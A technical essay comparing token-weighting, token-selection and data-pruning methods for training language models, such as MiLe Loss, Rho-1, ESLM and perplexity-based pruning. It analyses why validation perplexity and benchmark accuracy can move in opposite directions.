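Su and colleagues also trained 6.7B models with other values of g and measured perplexity on the Pile's validation set. The last two columns give the change from ordinary cross-entropy.

| g | Perplexity | Change in perplexity | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.473 | | |
| 0.5 | 5.467 | −0.1% | −0.001 |
| 1 | 5.492 | +0.35% | +0.003 |
| 2 | 5.608 | +2.5% | +0.024 |
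| 5 | 6.317 | +15.4% | +0.143 |

The five-shot average stayed above the cross-entropy model's for every value Su and colleagues tried up to g = 2. At g = 0.5, MiLe Loss improved both the benchmark average and perplexity. At g = 1, the setting used for the comparison of 59.68 with 58.66, perplexity was worse, but by so little that another random seed might reverse the difference. The run at g = 2 is better evidence of a mismatch, since perplexity was 2.5% worse and the benchmark average was still higher. When g is very large, benchmark scores fall as well, which Su and colleagues attribute to the neglect of easy tokens.

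The MiLe Loss paper attributes the rise in perplexity to the changing weight, which makes the loss differ from plain cross-entropy. If the implementation uses a stop-gradient, the effect must come from how a model with limited capacity divides that capacity among positions. Positions where the model is nearly certain count for less in the loss, so the model gets slightly worse at predicting them.

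### Common tokens and rare tokens

To find where perplexity changed, Su and colleagues sorted the vocabulary by frequency and split it into three groups. The easy group contained the most common tokens, which make up 80% of the text. The medium group covered the next 15%, and the difficult group the last 5%. At g = 1, perplexity fell noticeably in the medium and difficult groups and rose too little to notice in the easy group.

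These changes are compatible with a worse overall figure because the mean loss counts each group by its share of the text:

change in mean loss = 0.80 × easy + 0.15 × medium + 0.05 × difficult

Easy tokens carry four times as much weight in the mean loss as all the others together, and 16 times as much as the difficult ones. If the loss fell by 0.01 nats in both the medium and difficult groups, lowering their perplexity by about 1%, those groups would reduce the mean by only 0.002 nats. The mean rose by 0.0035 nats, so the loss on easy tokens would have to have risen by about 0.007 nats. That would raise their perplexity from, for example, 4.00 to 4.03, a difference too small to see on a chart.

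The arithmetic is correct, but the breakdown by next token is weaker evidence of learning than it appears, because any model that shifts some probability from common tokens to rare ones will do better on the rare ones. For example, if a common token has a true probability of 0.8 in some context and a rare one 0.2, a model that predicts 0.75 and 0.25 has a loss 0.22 nats lower on the rare token and 0.06 nats higher on the common one than a model that predicts the true probabilities. Its perplexity on the rare token is 20% lower only because it has moved probability there, and its average loss is 0.007 nats higher.

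A flatter distribution of this kind would explain the frequency chart but not the best benchmark results. Flattening a prediction doesn't change which token is most probable, and LAMBADA results depend on that token. So do TriviaQA results if the model answers by taking the most probable token at each step, as is usual. The TriviaQA gain also fits the idea that MiLe Loss improves predictions of rare tokens, because the answers are mostly names of people, places and things. Perplexities at each model's best temperature would distinguish the two explanations more clearly, but Su and colleagues report only ordinary perplexity.

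### How much the gains can bear

Su and colleagues report one score for each model and no spread between seeds. The eight commonsense tests have between 500 and about 10,000 questions each, so the standard error of one model's average is roughly 0.4 points. Because the models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference between two models is somewhat smaller than it would be with separate questions, perhaps 0.5 points. The gain of 1.02 points at 6.7B is therefore about twice the sampling error, and most of the other gains are smaller. The sampling error doesn't include variation between training seeds.

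MiLe Loss had a higher commonsense average than cross-entropy in all 12 comparisons, but these comparisons include only three independent pairs of models. The same models were tested with all three kinds of prompt, and the 200-billion-token models are continuations of the earlier ones. If the two losses were equally good, MiLe Loss would still win all three pairs one time in eight.

Su and colleagues searched over g using the same five-shot average they report, which adds a little to the doubt. If they chose g = 1 because it did well there, part of the gain is luck from picking the best of several runs. The best reason to think that MiLe Loss does something useful is its zero-shot gain of 3.55 points on TriviaQA. That benchmark played no part in the search, and it has more than 10,000 questions, so a gain that large is well outside sampling error.

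### TF-IDF weights

In 2026 a different weighting gave roughly the reverse result. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, wanted models to memorise less of their training text. They weighted each token by TF-IDF, an old measure from document search that is high for words that are frequent in one document and rare elsewhere. The weight is the number of times the token occurs in its own sequence, multiplied by

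ln[(1 + N) / (1 + d)] + 1

where N is the number of recent sequences and d is how many of them contain the token. They then rescaled the weights to average 1.

The formula doesn't always favour informative words. With 128 recent sequences, the second factor is 1 for a token found in all of them and 5.17 for a token found in only one. If "the" occurs 12 times in a sequence and "relativity" twice, "the" still gets the larger weight before rescaling, 12 compared with 10.3.

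These weights depend on the next token, so a perfectly trained model would have a higher perplexity than one trained with cross-entropy. Li and colleagues mostly found a lower one. They fine-tuned five existing models, in most cases with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, and accuracy on SQuAD, where the model has to pick the answer to a question out of a passage:

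| Model | Perplexity, cross-entropy | Perplexity, TF-IDF | SQuAD exact match, cross-entropy | SQuAD exact match, TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaMA 1.1B | 25.58 | 23.59 | 24.63 | 23.91 |
| TinyLLaMA 1.1B, all parameters | 20.94 | 16.06 | 79.00 | 78.40 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 17.23 | 18.36 | 54.59 | 54.26 |
| GPT-J 6B | 18.80 | 17.59 | 57.51 | 56.48 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 10.86 | 10.65 | 88.61 | 87.46 |
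| LLaMA-2 13B | 10.35 | 10.28 | 89.33 | 87.92 |

Perplexity improved in five of the six configurations, while SQuAD exact match fell in all six, by at most 1.41 points. Li and colleagues regard the SQuAD differences as noise, which is a little doubtful given that every configuration fell. However, the two sets of scores come from different fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned on SQuAD's training questions to measure exact match, and on a separate corpus built to test memorisation to measure perplexity.

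That corpus probably explains the fall in perplexity. It contained 20,000 sequences from the Pile and 100 passages from Wikipedia articles, with each passage repeated ten times. When all of TinyLLaMA's parameters were trained on it with cross-entropy, the model overfit the repeated passages and reproduced up to 128 tokens word for word. TF-IDF weights cut its average longest copied stretch from 8.30 tokens to 3.50, and perplexity improved far more in this configuration than in any other. Although the weighted loss had a worse minimiser, it seems to have kept the model from overfitting. Li and colleagues also caution that the test articles come from the same collection as the repeated passages, so the perplexities partly reflect each loss's effect on that kind of text.

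This is weak evidence about MiLe Loss, because its models were trained on 100 billion tokens rather than a few million. Li and colleagues warn that giving function words low weights when training from scratch might make it harder for a model to learn grammar.

### Token weights in Parameter Golf

Parameter Golf, a contest described in OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, offers a cleaner test of how token weights affect prediction, though on very small models. Participants had to reach the lowest loss on held-out web text with a model and training code that fitted into 16 megabytes and trained within ten minutes on eight H100 processors. The score was unweighted bits per byte, and there were no downstream benchmarks.

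In *Non-record*, contest participant JulianTang2027 weighted each token by how close its loss was to the batch average. The weights followed a bell curve with a width of two standard deviations, so tokens that were much easier or much harder than average counted for less. The model scored 1.1585 bits per byte, 0.014 worse than the unmodified model with the same seed and hardware. The unmodified design came from thwu1 (2026), who reports an average of 1.1428 over three seeds. The 0.014 gap is large for this contest, since five runs of another entry had a standard deviation of 0.0007 between seeds.

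While the real score got worse, the weighted validation loss looked better. A small example shows how this can happen. Of ten tokens, let nine have a loss of 1 nat and one a loss of 9. The hard token is three standard deviations above the mean, so its weight on the bell curve is 0.32, against 0.99 for the others. Now let training lower the nine easy losses to 0.95 and raise the hard one to 9.9:

| | Before | After |
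|---|---|---|
| Unweighted mean loss | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| Weighted mean loss | 1.28 | 1.27 |

Someone watching only the weighted loss would think the model was improving. JulianTang2027 also concludes that weights relative to the batch optimise something other than the contest's score. Its weight depends on the loss of the actual next token, so it changes the minimiser as well. MiLe Loss with a constant weight leaves the minimiser unchanged, and it gives more weight to uncertain positions instead of giving less to surprising tokens.

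Focal loss did even worse. In *Non-record*, ibarrajo (2026) found that focal loss with g = 2 raised a 33.6-million-parameter model's score from 1.1179 to 1.1460 bits per byte. ibarrajo's explanation is that well-predicted tokens still carry useful information about the distribution of words, and focal loss discards most of it. That may be right, but focal loss also makes predictions too flat, and refitting the temperature might have recovered part of the increase of 0.028 bits per byte. ibarrajo did not try smaller values of g, at which MiLe Loss did not harm perplexity.

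### Larger models

There seems to be no published replication of MiLe Loss above 6.7 billion parameters, or by an independent group at that size. The nearest large test is of a different method. *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining* (Sow, 2025) weighted whole training samples by their loss, rather than single tokens, in models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and reports faster convergence and better performance. This makes it more plausible that uneven weights can help at the scale of the largest MiLe model, but it doesn't test whether entropy is the right thing to weight by or whether the TriviaQA gain would appear again with a second seed.

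## Rho-1: computing the loss on selected tokens only

MiLe Loss weights tokens differently but still trains the model on all of them. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) gave every token a weight of either 1 or 0, a method they call Selective Language Modeling. The model reads the whole text, but only 60 to 70% of the tokens count towards the loss. The resulting models scored far higher on mathematics problems than models trained on every token, but their loss on the dropped tokens rose.

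### Choosing tokens by excess loss

Lin and colleagues first train a reference model with ordinary cross-entropy on a small body of carefully chosen text. The reference model then computes its loss on every token of a much larger corpus. Finally, the main model trains on the large corpus, and the software ranks the tokens in each batch by their excess loss:

excess loss = current model's loss − reference model's loss

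The training loss is the average cross-entropy over the top 60 or 70% of tokens in this ranking. The other tokens still serve as context, but the model gets no gradient for predicting them.

Suppose a forum page about a farm contains "12 + 35 = 47 hens kat91 Reply", where kat91 is a user name. Here are invented losses for the five tokens after "12 + 35":

| Token | Current loss | Reference loss | Excess loss | Selected |
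|---|---|---|---|---|
| = | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | yes |
| 47 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 1.70 | yes |
| hens | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | yes |
| kat91 | 8.50 | 8.90 | −0.40 | no |
| Reply | 1.50 | 2.40 | −0.90 | no |

At a selection ratio of 60%, the training loss includes three of the five tokens and is 1.30 nats instead of 2.78. The user name makes up 61% of the ordinary loss, but neither model can predict it, so its excess loss is negative. Selecting tokens by highest current loss would have picked the user name first.

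Like the weighted loss in Parameter Golf, this training loss can fall while perplexity over all five tokens rises, because the loss excludes "kat91" and "Reply".

The idea for the rule came from watching individual tokens during ordinary training. Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion more tokens of mathematical web pages. After every billion, they measured its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens, and they then fitted a straight line to each token's losses:

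| Loss during training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Stayed low | 51% |
| Fell | 26% |
| Rose | 12% |
| Stayed high | 11% |

A token's loss counts as falling or rising if the line changes by more than 0.2 nats, however high or low the loss is. The paper's names for these categories, "high to low" and "low to high", are therefore a little misleading, since a fall from 5.0 to 4.7 nats also counts as "high to low". Lin and colleagues suspect that the tokens with persistently high loss are mostly unpredictable. Many of the tokens whose loss kept fluctuating came from gibberish, timetables and bibliographic references. Excess loss should be small both for tokens the model already knows and for tokens no model could predict, so the selected tokens should be the ones the model can still learn.

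### A pull towards the reference model

Whether a position counts toward the loss depends on which token came next, so the distribution that minimises the loss can differ from the true one. Suppose a context has two possible next tokens, with true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the corpus. The reference model, trained on different text, assigns them 0.95 and 0.05. Suppose also, for simplicity, that training uses every token with an excess loss above zero, meaning every token to which the current model assigns a lower probability than the reference model does.

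While the model gives the first token a probability below 0.95, the loss includes only occurrences of that token, and training on them raises its probability. Above 0.95, the loss includes only occurrences of the second token, which lowers the first token's probability. The model therefore converges to the reference model's prediction, regardless of the true frequencies in the corpus. Its cross-entropy on the corpus is 0.64 nats instead of 0.50, and its perplexity is 1.90 instead of 1.65.

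In practice Lin and colleagues keep a fixed share of the tokens in each batch, so the threshold varies between batches. If the threshold were fixed at −0.5 nats, the model would settle at about 0.92, between the reference model's value and the true one. Real training stops long before that point, but selecting tokens by excess loss still pulls the model towards whatever distribution the reference model learned, as well as filtering out noise.

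### Gains in mathematics and on general benchmarks

In the main experiments, Lin and colleagues continued training TinyLlama and Mistral-7B on 15 billion tokens from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They computed the loss on 60% of the tokens for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral, and compared each model with one trained on every token. GSM8K contains school-level word problems and MATH contains competition problems. The average covers nine tests.

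| Model | Test | Before | All tokens | Selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | GSM8K | 2.9 | 6.4 | 29.8 |
| | MATH | 3.2 | 2.4 | 14.0 |
| | MMLU, science and maths | 16.1 | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| | Average | 13.4 | 21.6 | 38.1 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 41.2 | 42.9 | 66.9 |
| | MATH | 11.6 | 22.2 | 31.0 |
| | MMLU, science and maths | 49.5 | 52.6 | 54.6 |
| | Average | 52.0 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

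Training on selected tokens raised the average score over ordinary training by 16.5 points for the smaller model and 10.4 for the larger one. These gains are many times those from MiLe Loss and far too large to be noise between runs. DeepSeekMath-7B, which was trained on 500 billion tokens, averaged 68.4, only slightly more than the selected-token version of Mistral.

The gains are uneven, however. TinyLlama gained between 23 and 32 points on four sets of short word problems, but only 1.7 on the science and maths subjects of MMLU. The advantage also shrank when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the selected-token and ordinary models on the same 69,000 worked solutions, which use program code as well as text. The selected-token models then led by 6.2 points at 1.1B parameters and by 2.7 at 7B. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from familiarity with step-by-step solutions, which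 the ordinary models picked up quickly during fine-tuning.

For the general experiment, TinyLlama was trained on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. Token selection raised its average score over 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining* (Lin, Gou et al., 2024), the conference version of the paper, charts the gain on each test. GSM8K rose by 28.2 points, which accounts for 1.9 of the 6.8. MMLU and BoolQ each rose by 11.3. Gains were much smaller on three commonsense tests where the model chooses the most likely ending or completion of an everyday text: 1.4 points on HellaSwag, 0.9 on PIQA and 0.2 on WinoGrande.

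### Loss on selected and unselected tokens

Lin and colleagues tracked the loss on selected and unselected tokens separately during a training run of 4 billion tokens. Selection gave a lower loss than ordinary training on the selected tokens and on MetaMath, a set of mathematics questions and solutions. It also caused what they call a "significant rise" in the loss on unselected tokens. They saw no harm from this rise, but suggest that keeping an ordinary loss on general text and code might prevent overfitting.

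Rho-1 doesn't report perplexity over all tokens, which would show a mismatch directly, but that perplexity very probably got worse. The chart of the loss on selected tokens spans only about 0.12 nats. If selection improved that loss by the full 0.12 nats, and selected tokens made up 60% of the text, a rise of 0.18 nats on the remaining 40% would cancel the improvement. The chart for unselected tokens runs from 2.5 to 4.1 nats, and a rise that stands out on that scale is almost certainly larger than 0.18 nats.

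In a longer run, Lin and colleagues compared both losses with the average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH at five checkpoints, the last after 14 billion tokens. Accuracy went up as the loss on selected tokens went down. For unselected tokens the relation was reversed, so a lower loss went with worse accuracy. They fitted both relations with the curve

accuracy = log(a × loss + c)

The appendix gives *a* as positive for selected tokens and negative for unselected ones. That would mean accuracy rises with the loss on selected tokens, which contradicts the finding. Either the signs are swapped or the fit uses a reversed loss axis.

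Lin and colleagues conclude that the unselected tokens have a negative effect on performance, but the data don't establish this. The checkpoints all come from one type of training. Accuracy rose over time, while loss fell on the selected tokens and rose on the unselected ones because the model was trained only on the former. Anything else that rose steadily during the run would also correlate with accuracy. The comparison shows that a model can get much better at mathematics problems while getting worse at predicting a large part of a mathematical corpus. It doesn't show whether the model improved because it stopped learning those tokens, and training on a random 60% of tokens would have been a useful control.

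### How much of the gain comes from the reference data

The most serious objection is that the reference model introduces information about the target distribution. In the mathematics experiments, it was trained for three epochs on 500 million tokens of GPT-generated problems and solutions and human-curated material. One source, MetaMath, consists of rewritten training questions from GSM8K and MATH. The general reference model was trained on Tulu-v2 and OpenHermes-2.5, which are collections of instructions and answers for training assistants.

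The ordinary models had no exposure to the curated text, either directly or through a reference model. Since selecting tokens by excess loss pulls a model towards the reference model, the comparison partly measures the value of good mathematical data. The lower loss on MetaMath is also less impressive because the reference model had trained on that kind of text. A fairer baseline would be a model trained with ordinary cross-entropy on both OpenWebMath and the curated text, but the paper doesn't include one. It also doesn't give the reference models' own scores in the main experiments.

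The self-reference experiments remove the curated data. Here the reference model is TinyLlama after ordinary training on OpenWebMath, and it scores tokens from the same corpus. Lin and colleagues replaced excess loss with two other rules, one that drops tokens with a high reference loss and one that drops positions where the reference model's prediction has high entropy. The average covers six tests:

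| Tokens kept | Corpus | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | OpenWebMath | 6.3 | 21.5 |
| Low reference loss (70%) | OpenWebMath | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| Low reference entropy (70%) | OpenWebMath | 7.0 | 23.0 |
| Low on both (60%) | OpenWebMath | 7.1 | 24.8 |
| All | Proof-Pile-2 | 8.0 | 24.7 |
| Low on both | Proof-Pile-2 | 8.6 | 26.5 |

The average gain is 2.4 points with the reference loss and 3.3 with both rules together. On the same six tests, excess loss with the curated reference had raised the average by 22.6 points, so about six-sevenths of the improvement disappeared. The selection rule changed along with the data, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the reference text. But the GSM8K gain fell from 23.4 points to less than 1, and it is hard to see why a method that only removes noise would need synthetic word problems to improve on word problems.

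A smaller benefit seems to remain. Lin and colleagues tried 21 settings of the self-reference rules on OpenWebMath, and 19 of them beat ordinary training. The two exceptions kept only half of the tokens. The 3.3-point figure is the best of the 21 results, so it is probably somewhat too high. All 21 settings are also compared with a single baseline run, and if that run scored low by chance, every setting looks better than it should.

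The entropy rule is also hard to reconcile with MiLe Loss. It keeps positions where the prediction is confident, whereas MiLe Loss gives more weight to positions where the prediction is uncertain, yet both have reported gains. The two experiments differ in many ways, including whether the entropy comes from a fixed model or the one being trained. Still, it seems too early to say whether uncertain positions in general should get more weight or less.

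Lin and colleagues also tested whether a small reference model could guide a larger one. With TinyLlama as the reference for Llama-2-7B, the average rose only from 43.5 to 44.4. In all the main experiments, the reference and the trained model started from the same base model.

### Selection in models trained from scratch

Every model in these experiments was already fully pretrained, and TinyLlama had trained on most of the general corpus. Such a model has learned ordinary grammar and common phrases and can go without training on them for a while, but a new model still has to learn them. Lin and colleagues also didn't go beyond 7 billion parameters or 100 billion tokens, and they suggest that very large models may learn to focus on useful text without any selection.

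Later work has used token selection both for pretraining from scratch and for fine-tuning, as in *ssToken* (2025). In *ESLM*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) pretrained GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, books, code and other sources. Their method needs no reference model. It uses the model's first few layers to score each sequence in a batch and drops the lowest-scoring sequences. It then uses the full model to score the tokens in the remaining sequences and drops the lowest-scoring tokens. The score is either the loss or the entropy, so the method keeps the tokens that are hardest to predict or those where the model's predictions are most uncertain.

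Bal and colleagues included Rho-1 in their comparison. At 124 million parameters and a fixed compute budget, these were the averages over nine tests:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.52% |
| Rho-1 | 38.53% |
| ESLM, by entropy | 39.04% |
| ESLM, by loss | 39.35% |

Rho-1 showed no gain here, which supports the view that its large gains elsewhere depend on curated reference data similar to the test data, or on a model that is already well trained. But these models are too small to test that view well. None answered more than about 1% of TriviaQA questions correctly. The published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.6 points in each average, so ESLM's gains of 0.5 and 0.8 points may be noise.

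ESLM matched or improved validation perplexity, so token selection doesn't always produce a mismatch. This is probably because Bal and colleagues dropped only the lowest-scoring 5 to 20% of tokens at each stage. Tokens that the model already predicts well contribute little gradient, so leaving them out of a short run changes little. At 350 million parameters, ESLM reached a target loss with up to 22.5% fewer arithmetic operations. But current hardware handles such irregular training poorly, and at 124 million parameters ESLM took 9.9 to 11.7 hours to reach a loss that ordinary training reached in 5.3. Rho-1 took nearly twice as long as ESLM.

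In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used token selection to keep models from learning medicine, so a higher loss on the dropped tokens could be a sign of success. They used a classifier to label medical tokens in educational web text, then pretrained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and left those tokens out of the loss. In a second version, they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder so that the model couldn't read them.

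With the placeholder, the largest model's loss on medical articles was so high that an ordinary model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. The filtered 1.8B models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford found no noticeable drop on questions about biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects. They tested the models with questions partly because masking directly affects the loss on masked tokens, so raw cross-entropy is a biased test of what the model can do.

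A higher loss on unselected tokens can therefore mean that the model has become worse at something, and benchmarks will miss this if they don't test that ability. Rathi and Radford knew which ability they were removing. Rho-1 doesn't select tokens by topic, so it is much less clear what its model became worse at, and the nine mathematics tests were unlikely to show it.

### A correct token that gets in the way

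Lin and colleagues argue for dropping tokens mainly because those tokens are noisy, but the loss on a good token may sometimes do harm too. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, studied this with small models and an artificial language. For example, suppose a model learns that "Anna's mother is Beth" and "Beth's birthplace is Lyon". It must then complete "Anna's mother's birthplace is" without first writing "Beth".

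The training set contained single facts about two separate groups of 500 entities, and combined sentences about the first group only. Zhang and Chen then asked combined questions about the second group. A model could answer these only if it had learned a general way of looking up one fact and then the other.

They built models that run the same four layers twice. In the Baton-H design, the first pass makes a prediction at each position, and the second pass receives it as if it were a word in the text. After "Anna's mother's", the first pass should predict "Beth", so that the second pass can look up her birthplace. But ordinary training requires the model to predict the next token at that position, which is "birthplace". Zhang and Chen removed the loss on this one token and left everything else as it was. They also tested Baton-Q₀, in which a separate part of the network, with no loss of its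 own, finds the intermediate entity:

| Design | Loss on | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | every token | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | all but the second relation | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| | answers only | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Baton-Q₀ | every token | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| | all but the second relation | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| | answers only | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In Baton-H, removing a single target raised the rate at which the model combined facts about the second group from 0% to 93%, but this ability almost disappeared with further training. Zhang and Chen traced the decline in Baton-Q₀ to the second lookup, because the model could still recall both facts separately. They don't know what caused the decline.

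Random variation in the training text explains part of the problem. With sampled next tokens as targets, removing the loss on the second relation brought Baton-Q₀'s final accuracy only to 0.61. When Zhang and Chen replaced those targets with probabilities that treat all entities alike, the final accuracy was 0.99 without that loss and 0.58 with the loss on every token.

The second relation is valid text but hard to predict, because each entity has ten relations and any of them could follow. Even a good reference model would have high entropy there, so the entropy rule from the self-reference experiments would probably drop that token. A model that never trains on the token should predict it badly and have a higher perplexity, even if the model answers the questions better.

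There is little reason yet to expect the same effect in large language models. Baton-H and Baton-Q₀ have about 3.4 million parameters and were trained on only two sentence patterns. An ordinary eight-layer transformer answered at most 1.2% of the questions about the second group, even when the loss covered only the answers.

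## Pruned training data: better benchmarks, worse perplexity on the original corpus

Data pruning removes whole documents before training starts, whereas Rho-1 leaves individual tokens out of the loss. The model then trains on the remaining documents with ordinary cross-entropy, but dropping a document has the same effect as giving all its tokens a weight of 0. If a developer keeps half of a very large corpus and still trains on the same number of tokens, each kept document is twice as likely to be used, so its tokens have an average weight of 2.

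Pruning also changes the loss minimiser, because it selects documents by their whole text, including the tokens that follow any given context. Let k(v) be the share of documents kept by pruning among those in which token v follows the context. The minimiser on the pruned corpus gives v a probability proportional to k(v) p(v), where p(v) is its probability in the full corpus. Suppose that in the full corpus "The cell" continues with "phone" 60% of the time and "membrane" 40%, and that pruning keeps 80% of the documents with "phone" and 20% of those with "membrane". The minimiser then gives "membrane" a probability of 0.14, and perplexity on the original text rises from 1.96 to 2.39. After a page of biology the effect nearly disappears, because almost every such document continues with "membrane".

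### Pruning with a small reference model

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, pruned two public corpora with a reference model of only 125 million parameters. They split each corpus at random, trained the reference model on one part, and used it to compute the perplexity of every sample in the other part. At a selection rate of 50%, they had three rules for what to keep:

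- low: samples below the median perplexity
- medium: samples between the 25th and 75th percentiles
- high: samples above the median

They then trained new models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on the kept samples, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They had trained their reference model on a random part of the same corpus, so unlike Rho-1's, it introduced no curated outside text.

The two corpora differ a lot. The Pile combines 22 sources, and general web pages make up only 16% of it, while Dolma is 81% web pages. Ankner and colleagues tested the models on 33 question-answering tasks and rescaled each accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. On a four-choice test, for example, 40% correct becomes 20. These are the averages for the 1B models:

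| Samples kept | Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Low perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Medium perplexity | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| High perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

The best pruning rule differed between the two corpora. The medium rule did best on Dolma but slightly worse than no pruning on the Pile. Ankner and colleagues offer no theory for predicting the best rule for a new corpus.

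Ankner and colleagues picked the winning rules by these same scores, so the 3B models are a fairer test. Pruning raised the 3B models' average from 18.63 to 20.67 on the Pile and from 19.20 to 19.79 on Dolma. The pruned models reached the unpruned models' final accuracy in about 69% of the training steps on the Pile and 88% on Dolma. Each experiment was run only twice, so the 0.59-point gain on Dolma is somewhat uncertain.

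They also measured the 1B models' perplexity on a test split of the original, unpruned corpus:

| Training data | Test perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pile, all | 7.83 | 13.73 |
| Pile, high-perplexity half | 8.51 | 15.62 |
| Dolma, all | 13.53 | 13.84 |
| Dolma, medium-perplexity half | 14.33 | 15.35 |

Perplexity rose by 8.7% on the Pile and 5.9% on Dolma, or 0.083 and 0.057 nats. The MiLe Loss model with the published benchmark gains had only 0.35% higher perplexity than its baseline, so pruning produced a far larger mismatch without changing the loss formula. Ankner and colleagues conclude that a test split of the original corpus is probably not a fair measure of a model trained on pruned data, and that researchers should test pruning methods directly on benchmarks.

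### The same method judged by perplexity

A year earlier, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the same kind of pruning in *When Less is More* and judged it mainly by perplexity. (Marion also co-wrote *Perplexed by Perplexity*.) They trained 124-million-parameter models on subsets of a 7.6-billion-token sample of web pages and measured perplexity on held-out pages from the same crawl.

The best result came from using a 52-billion-parameter reference model and training on the middle half of the data. This lowered perplexity on the whole corpus by 0.97% compared with training on all of it, so pruning doesn't always make perplexity worse. But with 1.5-billion-parameter models, even random pruning sometimes beat training on all the data, which suggests that differences of about 1% may be noise.

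The choice of measure matters most when judging how large the reference model needs to be. The best pruning with the 52B reference gave 2.2% lower perplexity than the best with a 124M reference, which puts perplexity with the small reference about 1.3% higher than with no pruning. Judged by perplexity, a small model is therefore no use for choosing training data, yet a model of almost the same size chose data that improved a 3B model's benchmark accuracy. Similarly, anyone who judged the Pile and Dolma experiments by test perplexity would have rejected both winning rules. The two papers also differ in other ways, though. In particular, Marion and colleagues repeated their data several times, while Ankner and colleagues mostly didn't.

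*When Less is More* contains a hint of the same mismatch. One of its other pruning scores, EL2N, measures how far an early reference model's predicted probabilities are from the actual next tokens. Pruning by EL2N never beat the unpruned baseline on perplexity. But after Marion and colleagues fine-tuned the models on six language-understanding tasks, an EL2N model scored highest on each, with 68.6% against the baseline's 65.4% on one of the larger tasks. This is only weak support, because the EL2N results are the best of four pruning rates and scores on the smallest task varied by several points between runs.

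According to both papers, the text with the lowest perplexity under a reference model is the worst to train on. A model learns little from such text that it would not learn anyway.

### A test set with the old mixture

After pruning, the training data no longer has the same mixture of sources as a test split of the original corpus. On the Pile, pruning nearly doubled the shares of two web sources and cut the shares of biomedical papers, arXiv papers and GitHub code to a third or less of their original values.

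A simplified example shows how pruning can raise perplexity on the original corpus while helping on a benchmark. Suppose the corpus is half web text and half technical text, the benchmark resembles the web text, and the training budget is 20 billion tokens. Suppose also that after training on n billion tokens of one kind of text, the model's loss on that kind is 2.6 + 1/√n for web text or 1.4 + 1/√n for technical text, regardless of how much of the other kind it has seen. Pruning changes the training mix from 10 billion tokens of each to 16 billion of web text and 4 billion of technical text.

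| | Loss before pruning | Loss after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 2.916 | 2.850 |
| Technical text | 1.716 | 1.900 |
| Average on the old mixture | 2.316 | 2.375 |

The average loss rises by 0.059 nats and perplexity by 6%, from 10.1 to 10.8, even though the model has improved on the kind of text the benchmark uses. Loss rises more on the technical text than it falls on the web text because each extra token of the same kind reduces the loss less than the one before.

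The pruned model has the lower average loss only if web text makes up more than about 74% of the validation set.

Pruning can also lower perplexity on the original corpus if it removes text that a model can learn little from. A model can't learn to predict random strings, however many it trains on, so replacing most of them with ordinary prose barely raises its loss on the strings and lowers its loss on the prose. This may be why Marion and colleagues saw a small improvement on web pages.

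All of this assumes a limited training budget. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, removed that limit by training on a small sample of raw web pages, about 670 million tokens, for as many passes as helped. They compared the raw sample with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the tokens. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the raw sample than on all five filtered versions after enough training. They measured loss on three collections of cleaner text, so the choice of validation set did not give the raw data an advantage.

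They estimate that the same could happen with a 240-trillion-token crawl at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, far more than any training run uses today. Ankner and colleagues saw a milder version of the effect. When they trained the 1B models five times as long, the gain from pruning fell from 1.51 to 0.84 points on Dolma, but only from 1.89 to 1.74 on the Pile.

### Perplexity by domain

Ankner and colleagues report only overall perplexity, which can't show whether a model became slightly worse on all text or much worse on a few kinds. The benchmark scores by category suggest that the damage was uneven. In the 3B models trained on the Pile, pruning raised the language understanding score from 39.08 to 43.32 but lowered the score for symbolic problem solving, such as arithmetic and logic, from 4.88 to 2.91. The symbolic score also fell on Dolma, from 4.40 to 3.30. The symbolic scores were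 low even without pruning, so these drops barely affect the benchmark average.

*Paloma* is a test set designed to show such differences. It divides text from 16 sources into 546 domains, such as single subreddits, programming languages and academic fields, and reports a perplexity for each. The *Paloma* paper compares six 1B models trained in the same way on different corpora. The model trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that contains the papers' LaTeX source code. C4's cleaning filters had probably removed this kind of text.

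A perplexity of 391,171, or a loss of 12.9 nats per token, is far worse than guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. If such text made up 1% of a validation set and the model would otherwise have had a loss of 2.6 nats on that text, the overall perplexity would rise by about 11%, a larger increase than in either of Ankner and colleagues' experiments. A breakdown by domain would show that the other 99% was unaffected.

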